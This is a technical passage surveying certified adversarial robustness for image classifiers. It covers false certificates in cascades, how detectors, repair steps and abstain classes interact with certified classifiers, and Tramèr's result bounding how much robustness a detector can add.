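The one published comparison of the two objectives on CIFAR-10 is hard to use because its row is mislabelled as 2/255. The claimed CRA in that row, 28.32 per cent, is that of the small cascade at 8/255 (at 2/255 the claimed CRA is 56.65). The row lists an ERA of 23.79 per cent with the certifier's bounds and 22.92 with the substitute, but the main results, which use the substitute, list 23.79. The two values were probably swapped, in which case the attack again succeeded slightly more often with the certifier's bounds. The mistake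 does not affect the main results.

The single stage provides guarantees for 52.65 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, while the cascade's certificates provide none.

### Why MNIST fares so much worse

The number of stages does not explain the difference in false-certificate rates. Both MNIST cascades at ε = 0.3 have three stages and rates of 85 and 89 per cent, while the large CIFAR-10 cascade for ℓ2 changes has six stages and a rate of 2.7 per cent.

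How the stages were trained matters much more. For the small networks, the table compares the rates of false certificates (in per cent) in the released cascades with those Mangal and colleagues found in their three-stage cascades with independently trained stages.

| Data, norm and ε | Network | False certificates, trained in sequence | False certificates, trained independently | Natural accuracy, trained independently |
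|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | small, exact | 88.71 | 0.32 | 99.14 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | small | 81.93 | 0.27 | 98.69 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | small | 88.87 | 3.60 | 84.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | small | 11.51 | 6.43 | 62.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | small | 16.00 | 9.05 | 27.44 |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | small, exact | 44.72 | 0.02 | 87.78 |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | small | 40.93 | 0.00 | 87.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | small | 3.61 | 3.29 | 55.88 |

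(The paper prints 0.0002 where the table has 0.02. As a percentage that would be less than one image, so it is presumably a fraction, one image in 4,742.)

The fairest comparisons are MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the sequentially and independently trained cascades both have three stages. Independent training cuts the rate of false certificates from 88.87 to 3.60 per cent on MNIST, but only from 16.00 to 9.05 per cent on CIFAR-10. Nearly all the false certificates on MNIST therefore depend on sequential training, while many on CIFAR-10 occur without it.

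This fits the hypothesis that later stages trained in sequence are close to constant functions. Voting experiments on the same networks give it some further support. An unweighted vote among the six stages of the top MNIST cascade labels only 61.68 per cent of natural digits correctly, while the best stage alone labels 98.96 per cent correctly, so most of the other stages must mislabel many natural digits.

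This may hurt MNIST more than CIFAR-10 because the first MNIST stage leaves very little for the others to learn from. At ε = 0.1 it certifies about 95 per cent of the digits, leaving only a few unusual ones for the later stages. At ε = 0.3, however, the best stage certifies only 56 to 58 per cent, close to the 53 per cent for the large CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, and the cascade's certificates fail about eight times as often. The number of examples left for the later stages therefore can't be the whole explanation.

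The radius probably matters too. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is nearly 13 times as large as one of 2/255, and 0.3 is 38 times as large. For ℓ2 changes, Wong and colleagues note that any two MNIST digits are at least 3.24 apart, so a change of 1.58 can cover almost half the distance to another digit. With that much room, an attacker may easily remove the first stage's certificate. The cascade then returns a wrong label if the next stage is close to constant, but usually returns the right one if the next stage is a good classifier trained on all the digits. On CIFAR-10 the permitted change is so small that the first stage may keep more of its certificates, whatever the later stages are like. This would explain both tables, but it is conjecture. Testing it would require counting how often the attack can remove the first stage's certificate, which Mangal and colleagues don't report.

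The false certificates that remain after independent training seem to be more common when the stages disagree more often. For each norm, the rate of false certificates is lowest where the cascade is accurate on natural images and highest where it is inaccurate, which fits because accurate classifiers have fewer chances to disagree. However, eight cascades are too few to establish the pattern.

These independently trained cascades also show that a quick comparison of the ERA with the claimed CRA can miss false certificates. All fifteen released cascades fail this test. Six of the eight independently trained ones pass it, yet the attack found false certificates in five of those six. In the second row of the table above, the claimed CRA is 96.25 per cent and the ERA is 97.4 per cent. The ERA also counts correctly labelled images that had no certificate but survived the attack, and these offset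 the false certificates, so one has to check each certified image.

### After publication

Mangal and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. Between then and October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication, a stronger attack on the same cascades, a correction of the figures, or a new CRA for a cascade of this kind. Some recent certified ensembles combine their members differently. *CEAR* (2026), for example, uses weighted aggregation under randomized smoothing instead of taking the label from whichever stage has a certificate.

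The measured rates come from one group's experiments, but the theorem does not depend on them. The attack code and network weights are public, so others could rerun the CIFAR-10 attack for ℓ2 changes with larger steps to check whether its low rates are real.

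## Four ways to connect a detector to a certified classifier

In a cascade, the stages' certificates determine which classifier's output is used. Many other systems leave such decisions to a detector, a separate component D that examines the received input z and either flags it as looking altered, D(z) = 1, or does not, D(z) = 0. Detectors are popular because researchers can add them to a finished classifier and have mostly assumed that noticing an alteration is easier than labelling the altered picture correctly. Tramèr (2022) disputes this assumption in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

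Suppose we have a classifier F with a sound certifier c for radius ε, and we want to add a detector. How much of F's guarantee remains depends on what the system does with the inputs the detector flags. In the formulas below, x is the natural input, z is any input within ε of x, and H is the whole system.

### Rejecting flagged inputs

The simplest system rejects whatever the detector flags and sends the rest to F:

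H(z) = ⊥ if D(z) = 1, and F(z) if D(z) = 0.

If c returns yes at x, then F(z) = F(x) for every z in the ball, so H(z) is either F(x) or ⊥. When F(x) is correct, no attacker who stays within ε can obtain a wrong label, however bad the detector is. The detector needs no certificate for this guarantee because it can only replace a label with ⊥.

The system may no longer give the same answer everywhere in the ball. F alone would give every z the same label, but an attacker can now search the ball for a z that the detector flags, which would force a rejection. At a certified and correctly labelled x, the detector can only hurt, because F already labels every z in the ball correctly. The detector can help only at inputs that F cannot certify, where it may stop some attacks, but there is no proof that it stops them all.

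The usual definitions treat a forced rejection as harmless. Tramèr counts an error at x if the system mislabels or rejects x itself, or if it gives some z in the ball a label other than the correct one or ⊥, so rejection counts as an error only on natural inputs. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, draw the same distinction but measure the two kinds of error separately. Their natural error is the share of natural inputs that the system mislabels or rejects, and their adversarial error is the share for which some z in the ball gets a wrong label. They minimise the natural error plus λ times the adversarial error, so a larger λ makes the system more cautious.

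Laidlaw and Feizi justify this with the examples of a diagnostic system that orders further tests when in doubt and a self-driving car that comes to a controlled stop. One extra test does little harm. But if somebody with a printed sticker can stop every car on a road, forced rejection is a successful attack, and the definitions do not penalize it. Anyone who needs an answer every time should therefore count forced rejections as successful attacks too.

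One can recover the guarantee that H is constant on the ball around x by also certifying the detector, which means proving that D(z) = 0 for every z in the ball. A detector is a two-class classifier, so ordinary certifiers apply to it. If F keeps its label within a radius r₁ of x and D keeps its decision within r₂, then H is constant within the smaller radius. A detector certified this way cannot flag any altered version of x within the ball, but this does no harm because F gives them all the same label as x.

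### Routing flagged inputs to the certified classifier

Certified classifiers usually label fewer natural pictures correctly than unprotected ones. If most inputs are natural, it seems wasteful to use the certified classifier for all of them. One could instead let a more accurate, unprotected classifier G handle whatever the detector does not flag:

H(z) = F(z) if D(z) = 1, and G(z) if D(z) = 0.

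Without a certificate for the detector, this system guarantees nothing at x, even if F is certified there. F's certificate covers only F's label, so an attacker can bypass F by finding a z that the detector doesn't flag and G mislabels.

Suppose, for example, that F labels 600 of 1,000 test images correctly with a certificate. G labels 950 of the natural images correctly but is robust on none, because every image has some altered version that G mislabels. For 800 of the images, the attacker can find such a version that the detector also fails to flag. The system mislabels these altered versions, so it is robust on at most 200 images, whereas F alone would be certifiably robust on 600.

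Even 200 is optimistic. On those images the attacker can still send a flagged input, so F has to be robust there too. If F's 600 certified images are spread evenly, only 120 of them fall among the 200. In the worst case none do, and F's certificates protect nothing. More generally, if the attacker succeeds against detector and G together on E images, then at least 600 − E of F's certified images stay robust. That is no promise at all once E reaches 600, and to be sure of keeping 500 of them the system can afford only 100 successes. (Evading the detector with one altered image and fooling G with another doesn't count, because the attacker has to do both with the same image.)

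Certifying the detector is less straightforward here than when it only rejects inputs. Suppose we prove that D is constant on the ball around x. If D flags the whole ball, F answers everywhere in it, including at x, so the guarantee holds but G adds no accuracy there. If D flags nothing in the ball, G answers for every altered version and x has no protection. Each image certified this way therefore gets either G's accuracy or F's robustness. Horváth and colleagues accept this and use a router that sorts images by how easy they look to certify, not by whether somebody has altered them.

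A one-sided certificate for the detector can give an image both a certified label and an answer from G. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a detector certified at ε if it flags every z within ε of a natural input x at which the classifier's label differs from its label at x. The detector may also flag natural inputs. If D is certified for G in this sense, every unflagged z in the ball has G(z) = G(x). If F is also certified at x and F(x) = G(x), every flagged z gets that same label from F. H is therefore constant on the ball, and G still answers at x whenever x is unflagged.

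The difficulty is building such a detector for an unprotected G. Flagging every input satisfies the definition but sends them all to F.

### Repairing flagged inputs

Some defences try to undo the alteration. They pass flagged inputs through a repair step R, such as a denoiser, before classifying them:

H(z) = F(R(z)) if D(z) = 1, and F(z) if D(z) = 0.

It helps to leave the detector out at first and repair everything, so that H(z) = F(R(z)). The certifier now runs on the repaired picture R(x). A certified radius of r means that F gives one label to every picture within r of R(x), but the attacker's change happens before the repair. If R is L-Lipschitz, then

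‖R(z) − R(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖z − x‖,

so R(z) stays within r of R(x) as long as z is within r/L of x. With r = 0.35 and L = 5, the guarantee for the original picture reaches only 0.07.

An L below 1 makes r/L larger than r, but it doesn't necessarily make the system more robust. Suppose R halves every pixel value and we adapt F so that the system labels pictures exactly as before. L is then 0.5, but the decision boundaries in the repaired space are also twice as close, so r halves and r/L is unchanged. Without a known upper bound on L, a certificate at R(x) guarantees nothing about altered versions of x. L is about as hard to bound for a neural denoiser as for a classifier. Randomized smoothing with a denoiser doesn't need this bound, because the proof treats the denoiser and classifier as one base classifier.

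With the detector back in place, the bound fails even if L is known. Two almost identical pictures can lie on either side of the detector's boundary, so F receives one repaired and the other untouched. The map from z to F's input then has a jump, which no finite L can bound. A certificate at R(x) applies to the flagged neighbours of x, and a certificate at x applies to the unflagged ones.

The guarantee holds again if F is certified at x with radius ε and at R(x) with radius L·ε, and F(x) equals F(R(x)). H then gives that label throughout the ball, whatever the detector does. A smaller change is to remove the detector and repair every input, which needs only the certificate at R(x). But every natural image then goes through the repair step, which may make it harder to classify.

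A repair step can also do damage when nobody attacks. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) places its repair after an existing detector called A²D. If the detector makes an error, the repair can create a new adversarial example, which the paper describes as an inherent limitation of the design. In its tests on CIFAR-10, four versions of A²D wrongly flagged about 4 to 14 per cent of natural pictures. The version with the fewest false flags caught 77.5 per cent of the altered pictures on average, and the others caught about 94 to 95 per cent. F may have a valid certificate at a wrongly flagged picture x, but the system does not use it because F receives R(x) instead.

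### Using the certificate as the detector

No separate detector is needed if the system rejects every input that it cannot certify:

H(z) = F(z) if c(z) = yes, and ⊥ if c(z) = no.

Any label this system returns equals F(x), the classifier's label at the natural input. The proof is the earlier argument about a certificate at the received input. If H(z) is not ⊥, then c(z) = yes, and x lies within ε of z, so F(x) = F(z) = H(z).

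*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) described this use of a certificate in section 3.1, a year before the cascades. A deployed system does not know the correct class, so the detector checks whether the predicted class still scores higher than every other class in the worst case. It has no false negatives for changes up to ε, but it has false positives because some natural images lie near a decision boundary and the certifier is incomplete.

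On MNIST with ℓ∞ changes of 0.1, their network mislabelled 1.80 per cent of natural test digits, and 5.82 per cent had no certificate for the correct label, so the system would reject about 4 per cent of all digits even though the network labels them correctly. On Fashion-MNIST with changes of the same size, the corresponding figures were 21.73 and 34.53 per cent, so it would reject nearly 13 per cent. This share depends heavily on how the network is trained. For a network trained in the ordinary way on MNIST, the certifier could not prove the correct label for any digit, so the system would reject every digit that the network labels correctly.

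The proof requires no certificate at x, and so this system protects more inputs than the CRA suggests. Consider the largest CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues, with ε = 36/255 in the ℓ2 norm:

- It labels 92.7 per cent of natural pictures correctly. For all of these, an attacker can obtain the correct label or a rejection, but never a wrong label.
- Its CRA is 81.7 per cent. These pictures receive their correct label if nobody alters them.
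- At least 55.8 per cent receive their correct label whatever the attacker does within ε.

The last figure holds because moving the input by a distance d shrinks a margin certifier's radius by at most d. If the radius at x is above 2ε, it is still above ε at every z in the ball, so the attacker cannot force a rejection. Hu and colleagues certify 55.8 per cent of the pictures at 108/255, which is 3ε, more than the 2ε required. For the remaining 7.3 per cent of pictures, F is wrong even before any attack, and the system may certify the wrong label.

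Laidlaw and Feizi analyse an idealised form of this design, in which the system knows the exact distance from an input to F's decision boundary and abstains if that distance is at most γ. Give the distance a minus sign where F mislabels the natural input, and write P(t) for the share of natural inputs whose signed distance is below t. Their theorem states that

natural error = P(γ), and adversarial error ≤ P(ε − γ).

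The natural error consists of the inputs that F mislabels and those that the system rejects for being too close to the boundary. For the adversarial error, an attacked input must end up more than γ past the boundary for the system to return a wrong label. With a budget of ε, an attacker can achieve this only if the input starts on the correct side less than ε − γ from the boundary, or is already on the wrong side.

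Suppose, to invent some figures again, that 10 per cent of natural inputs have a signed distance below 0, 25 per cent below ε/2 and 40 per cent below ε. The errors in per cent are then:

| Threshold γ | Natural error | Adversarial error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never abstain) | 10 | 40 |
| ε/2 | 25 | 25 |
| ε | 40 | 10 |

The last row shows the system that rejects uncertified inputs, using an exact certifier. Its adversarial error is no higher than F's ordinary error rate, consistent with the proof above.

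For deep networks, nobody can compute the exact distance in reasonable time. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore attack each received input and abstain if the attack changes the label. A failed attack doesn't prove that the input is robust, so this version has no guarantee. They also trained a single network to both classify and abstain. In their tests, it had lower natural and adversarial error than the distance rule, but it has no guarantee either.

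### A certified detector for an ordinary network

Zhang and colleagues want the same protection for networks that nobody trained to be certifiable. They start from the margin q, the gap between the two highest scores. If z is an altered version of x with a different label, the alteration first had to cancel the margin at x and then build up the new one at z, so

q(z) + q(x) ≤ √2 · L · ε.

A system that rejects every z with q(z) ≤ √2·L·ε therefore rejects every successful attack within ε. With ε = 0.141, the threshold is about 0.2 for L = 1 and about 1.0 for L = 5. This rule is equivalent to the margin certifier, which certifies z at ε exactly when the margin is above √2·L·ε. Knowing q(x) would allow a lower threshold, but the system never receives x.

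L is again the problem, because the computable bounds for an ordinary pretrained network are so high that the system would reject nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues replace L with a local estimate, which they obtain by perturbing the received input and measuring how quickly the margin changes. Their guarantee then covers an attack only if the estimate is high enough for that particular pair of x and z. Checking this requires both pictures, so it is possible in an experiment but not in a deployed system, which has only z.

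On CIFAR-10 with a standard network, their detectors rejected every altered picture tested within ε, and 62 to 82 per cent of those pictures met the condition for a proof. But at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, one of the two detectors also wrongly rejected 93.6 per cent of natural CIFAR-10 pictures. Adversarial training of the network reduced this to 32.2 per cent. On ImageNet at a distance of 0.1, they report rejecting 3.6 per cent of natural pictures with one recent network.

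For routing, the one-sided certificate would make it safe to let an unprotected G classify images. But with a valid global L, the detector would send almost every natural image to F, leaving little reason to have G. With the local estimate, G would classify more images, but without a guarantee for every image.

### Putting a classifier in place of the rejection

A system that rejects a third of its natural inputs is hard to sell, and it's tempting to let another classifier G answer instead:

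H(z) = F(z) if c(z) = yes, and G(z) if c(z) = no.

This is a two-stage cascade with G as the fallback. The proof no longer holds, because a returned label may come from G, and soundness of c implies nothing about G.

In the earlier number-line example where F certifies A at the natural input 0.5 but has no certificate at 1.4, an attacker who sends 1.4 can only block the answer if the system rejects uncertified inputs. If the system instead passes them to a G that always gives B, the attacker obtains the label B.

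Labels that F returns with a yes still equal F(x). The system therefore keeps part of its guarantee if it always returns the certificate along with the label, and if the user treats every uncertified label as unprotected. A user who ignores G's labels in this way is back to rejection. (A yes is still not a certificate for the system as a whole, since G may have answered at x.)

A system that keeps G's answers has a constant label around a certified x only if G gives the label F(x) to every z that F cannot certify in the ball around x. Another unprotected network is not guaranteed to do this, but a person might if the change is too small to see. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending rejected uploads to human reviewers in content moderation, asking for a second proof of identity in face recognition, and bringing a vehicle to a safe stop. The last two return no class label, so they leave the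 proof intact.

### How uncertified detectors have performed

If a separate detector has no certificate, the only evidence that it works comes from testing, and the tests have to include attackers who know about the detector. Detectors have done poorly in such tests. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all ten with attacks aimed at both the detector and the classifier. Five of the detectors made the system no more robust, three made it slightly more robust, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six did much worse than expected even when the attacker ignored them.

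Early optimism about detectors came partly from results on MNIST digits that did not carry over to the photographs in CIFAR-10. Two detectors caught about 98 per cent of altered digits when the attacker did not try to evade detection. On CIFAR-10, the same approach had to reject 40 per cent of natural pictures to catch 70 per cent of the altered ones.

Testing then improved, but defences remained vulnerable. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that hardly any defences were tested against attacks designed for them in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one, although almost all had passed such a test by their own developers. Not all 13 were detectors, but three are among the 14 detectors that Tramèr surveyed two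 years later. He found that the great majority of those 14 had not been tested against attacks designed for them.

Newer detectors do somewhat better. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the verifier, on altered pictures made to mislead both networks. The system rejects an input if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's label. The table shows how the system performed against attackers who knew about the verifier. All figures are percentages, and the evasion rates count only altered pictures that already fool the classifier.

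| Data | Natural inputs rejected | Evasion, ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 | Evasion, ℓ2 changes of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 57.2 | 95.6 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 5.1 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| STL-10 (larger photographs, ten classes) | 5.3 | 51.3 | 37.6 |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that the verifier clearly outperformed older detectors under the ℓ∞ attacks, so an evasion rate of 57 per cent is an improvement. They trained it only on ℓ∞ changes, and on two of the three datasets it stopped almost nothing under the ℓ2 attack, so the routing example's 800 evasions in 1,000 look realistic. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) combines two scores computed from the classifier's internal layers. Each score was generally weakest against attacks aimed directly at it, which suggests that neither is safe alone and is a reason to use both.

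Developers of large language models also use screens, typically classifiers that block a user's request or the model's draft answer if it looks harmful. This resembles the system that rejects flagged inputs, except that neither the screen nor the model has a certificate. A proof would also need a defined set of all the ways to reword or disguise a request, as a counterpart to the ε-ball, and there is no agreed set for open-ended text. The evidence for these screens therefore consists of measurements, chiefly the share of test attacks they stop and the share of harmless requests they block.

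## How much robustness a detector can add

Most detectors have failed against attackers who took them into account. Someone might still build a better one, but Tramèr proved a limit on how much robustness any detector can add. If a system with a detector withstands changes of size ε, one can convert it into a classifier that never rejects an input and withstands changes of size ε/2. If computing time is unlimited, a detector can therefore at most double the size of the changes that a classifier can withstand.

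By Tramèr's theorems, two claims about CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes are equivalent, apart from computing time. The first is that a classifier has 90 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255. The second is that a system labels 90 per cent of the natural images correctly and either labels correctly or rejects every altered version of those images up to 8/255. The second claim sounds more modest, but the first would have been a major advance in 2022, when the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79 per cent.

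### From a detector to a classifier

Let H be a system that returns a label or ⊥. Its robust risk with detection at distance ε is the share of natural inputs x, with correct label y, for which

H(x) ≠ y, or H(z) ∉ {y, ⊥} for some z within ε of x.

The robust accuracy with detection is 100 per cent minus this risk. Tramèr builds a classifier F from H that handles a received input z as follows:

1. If H gives z a label, F returns that label.
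2. If H rejects z, F searches within ε/2 of z for an input x′ that H does not reject, and returns H(x′).
3. If there is no such input, F returns a random label.

Theorem 4 states that F's robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than H's robust risk with detection at ε. To prove it, take a natural input x on which H is robust in this sense, and any z within ε/2 of x. If H labels z, the label is y. If H rejects z, the search must find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and H labels it. The search may find some other x′, but by the triangle inequality

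d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so H cannot give x′ a wrong label, and F returns y. F also labels at least as many natural inputs correctly as H, since it copies H wherever H answers.

The same rule applies to error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three to turn one message into the other. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit by choosing the nearest valid message. Natural images correspond to the valid messages, and F's search corresponds to decoding.

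The proof works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. It does not cover adversarial patches, such as stickers, because the usual measure of a patch's size, the number of adjoining pixels it changes, does not satisfy the inequality.

### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, a classifier F that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε (Theorem 5). The detector rejects z if F changes its label anywhere within ε/2 of z, and otherwise returns F(z). If F is correct and robust at ε/2 around a natural input x, the detector accepts x. If it also accepts some z within ε of x, then F is constant on each of the balls of radius ε/2 around x and z. Both balls contain the midpoint between x and z, so F(z) = F(x).

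Unlike Theorem 4, this construction reduces accuracy on natural inputs. The detector rejects every natural input at which F is not robust, so its natural accuracy drops to F's robust accuracy. The detector is Laidlaw and Feizi's distance rule with the threshold γ set to ε/2, where their formulas for natural and adversarial error give the same value.

With a certifier, one can run such a detector in practice by rejecting every z that has no certificate at ε/2. A classifier's CRA at one radius is therefore a lower bound on the detector's robust accuracy at twice that radius. For example, the largest CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues (2026) has a CRA of 81.7 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Rejecting every input without a certificate at that radius gives a robust accuracy with detection of at least 81.7 per cent at 72/255.

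### What the computing time concedes

F's search in Theorem 4 is an optimisation problem over a neural network, and nobody knows how to solve such problems efficiently, so the theorem does not turn a good detector into a usable classifier. It also does not extend computational hardness results from classifiers to detectors. For some artificial tasks, learning a robust classifier is provably hard under standard cryptographic assumptions, but a robust detector could still be easy to learn, because the theorem would only turn it into a slow classifier.

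Tramèr relies on sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given test error, because the existence of a slow robust classifier would not be surprising in itself. Human vision is presumably a robust classifier already. F uses H exactly as trained and needs no further examples. So if data limits robust classifiers, a claim about a detector is as surprising as the matching claim about a classifier.

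Some evidence suggests that data is the limit. Adversarial training can reach 100 per cent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, yet it does much worse on test images. For a synthetic task with two Gaussian distributions, robustness provably requires more examples than standard accuracy does, however much computation is available. F also computes only when answering, so it gains nothing from longer training. This part of the argument depends on current methods, and it would fail if someone found a way to gain robustness through heavy computation at the moment of use.

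Limits that hold for all classifiers, including slow ones, do carry over. If no classifier with a certain natural accuracy can have a robust risk below β at ε, no detector with that natural accuracy can have one below β at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 instead of 2ε, but that stronger claim does not follow from Theorem 4.)

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 detectors. Where the developers had published only error rates, he added the rates of natural images wrongly flagged, altered images missed and natural images mislabelled, and counted the remainder as robust. This can count an image twice, so the actual claims may be stronger. He then looked up how accurate the best available classifier was under attack at half the radius. The table shows six of the comparisons, in per cent.

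| Data, norm and ε | Detector: claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier: robust accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2, 8.9 | 74 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 2.9 | 75 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 4.0 | 56 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66 | 79 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 10/255 | 76 | 30 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 26/255 | 7 | 5 |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier better than the best one known. Tramèr calls these implied classifiers far superior, which is fair for the nine that are better by more than ten points. The other three are better by between two and seven points.

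The claim in the first row cannot be right. An ℓ2 change of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker can often simply send a different digit. In the other cases, the theorem implies that the developers either unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification or tested their detectors too weakly. Weak testing is more likely, since later attacks completely broke several of these detectors. A reader can check a new detector the same way from published figures, without running a new attack, as long as the classifier used for comparison is up to date.

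### One network with one certificate

The check says little against detectors that come with a proof. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, obtain one by making rejection an extra class of the classifier itself. A network for CIFAR-10 then computes eleven scores, and the system abstains if the eleventh is the highest. Write s_k(z) for the score of class k, and s_a(z) for the score of the abstain class. An image x with correct label y passes verification if, for every wrong label k and every z in the ε-ball around x,

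max( s_y(z) − s_k(z), s_a(z) − s_k(z) ) ≥ 0.

This approach avoids the problem with cascades and separate detectors, where no certificate covers the choice between components. The proof includes the score that triggers a rejection, so the certificate applies to the whole system's output. It also requires less than separate certificates for a classifier and a detector would, because the network may label some altered versions of x and reject others, as long as it never assigns a wrong label. An attacker may therefore still be able to force a rejection.

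Interval bounds need an adjustment to handle the maximum. Suppose a hidden unit v ranges from 0 to 1 over the ball, with s_y − s_k = 1 − 2v and s_a − s_k = 2v − 0.5. The lowest values of these differences are −1 and −0.5, so bounding them separately cannot show that the larger one stays at or above zero. But the larger of two numbers is never below their average, which here is 0.25 for every v, so the image passes. In general, the certifier searches for non-negative weights that sum to 1 and keep the worst-case weighted average at or above zero.

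The training loss also has to allow for rejection. It combines the ordinary loss on natural images, the worst-case loss for the correct label, and a worst-case loss that is low if either the correct label or the abstain class scores well. The weights on these terms set the balance between natural accuracy and robustness.

### Several abstain classes

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to several abstain classes, any of which causes a rejection. It illustrates the benefit with three equal-sized clusters of inputs on the number line, with natural inputs around 0 and adversarial inputs around −10 and 10. A network with no hidden layers and one abstain class can cut the line only once. Its best cut is at 5, which misses all the inputs around −10 and gives an error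 of about 34 per cent. With two abstain classes, the network can cut at −5 and 5, which reduces the error to about half a per cent.

A network with a single abstain class could compute the same function by adding a layer that merges several abstain classes into one, but the extra layer loosens the interval bounds. In a small example with 400 points, the certifier failed on 13 points for a two-layer network with two abstain classes and on 21 for the equivalent three-layer network.

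Training doesn't always make use of the extra classes. The number-line example has a local minimum where both abstain classes cut near 5, so the second adds nothing. Baharlouei and colleagues call this model degeneracy. They also found it on CIFAR-10, where a shallow network did worse with ten abstain classes than with one. To counter it, they take the weights from the certifier's average and add a penalty to the training loss when an abstain class's average weight over a batch of images is too low. Without this penalty, four abstain classes worked best on CIFAR-10 and three on MNIST. With it, performance was nearly the same for any number from four to twenty, so the number needed little tuning.

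The table shows their results for deeper networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes. Robust error is the percentage of test images that fail verification. β-CROWN is a tighter verifier that splits uncertain ReLU units into a negative and a positive case, but it is too slow to use in training.

| Abstain classes | Verifier | Natural error, 8/255 | Robust error, 8/255 | Natural error, 16/255 | Robust error, 16/255 |
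|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | intervals | 50.51 | 68.44 | 68.97 | 78.12 |
| one | intervals | 55.60 | 63.63 | 66.37 | 67.92 |
| several | intervals | 56.72 | 61.45 | 66.25 | 64.57 |
| several | β-CROWN | 56.72 | 57.55 | 66.25 | 62.81 |

The first abstain class helps most at the larger radius, where it lowers the robust error by ten points. Baharlouei and colleagues report a further gain of more than 5 points on CIFAR-10 from using several abstain classes, but that figure compares β-CROWN with interval bounds. When both use interval bounds, the gain is 2.2 points at 8/255 and 3.4 points at 16/255.

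Another reason to prefer the interval figures is that the β-CROWN result appears to conflict with a separate test at 8/255. A gradient attack in that test succeeded on 60.29 per cent of images, but β-CROWN left only 57.55 per cent unproved, and an attack cannot succeed on an image with a valid proof. The two tests may have used different networks, since the natural errors differ slightly, and they may have counted rejected natural images differently. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

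Tramèr compared the network with one abstain class to the prediction of his Theorem 5. A certified classifier from 2020 had a CRA of 39 per cent at 4/255 and 33 per cent at 8/255, so the theorem predicts that a slow detector could reach those figures at 8/255 and 16/255. The network of Sheikholeslami and colleagues runs efficiently and reached 36.4 and 32.1 per cent, within three points of the prediction. With several abstain classes and interval bounds, the CRA is 38.6 per cent at 8/255, almost exactly as predicted, and 35.4 per cent at 16/255, which seems to exceed the prediction.

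That last figure uses a different measure from Tramèr's. The robust error of 64.57 per cent is lower than the natural error of 66.25 per cent, so some images must pass verification even though the network rejects them unaltered. Tramèr's measure counts those images as errors, which caps the robust accuracy with detection at 33.75 per cent.

The agreement is good, but Tramèr considers it less meaningful than the check of uncertified detectors, because more computing time clearly helps with certification. With unlimited time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every point in the ball. A better certified classifier at 4/255 would also raise the prediction.

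### What rejection costs

All these measures penalize rejecting a natural image but not rejecting an altered one. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove that this forces a trade-off between natural and adversarial error in two-class problems. If the classifier's decision boundary stays fixed and the region where it abstains grows, natural inputs in the added region that used to get the correct label now count as errors, and altered inputs there that used to get the wrong label no longer do. The natural error therefore rises and the adversarial error falls, whatever the attack and wherever the added region lies, as long as both kinds of input occur in it.

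This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it doesn't show how much robustness is gained per rejected natural image. For inputs on a line, Al Makdah and colleagues show that widening the best region slightly at any edge must reduce adversarial error by the same amount per unit of added natural error. If one edge gave a larger reduction, widening the region there and narrowing it elsewhere would improve it. They also found the trade-off on MNIST, with four classifiers that abstained when their highest class probability fell below a threshold.

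They conclude that abstaining can improve robustness only at the expense of natural performance. That holds for a fixed boundary, but retraining can improve both. At 16/255, the network with one abstain class has lower natural and robust error than the network without one.

A score that doesn't penalize rejecting altered images can also hide a serious weakness. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) examined a method called CCAT on MNIST with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4. CCAT rejected only 1.82 per cent of natural digits and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50 per cent. Yet for 99.30 per cent of the digits, an attacker could force a rejection with a change of 0.02 or less.

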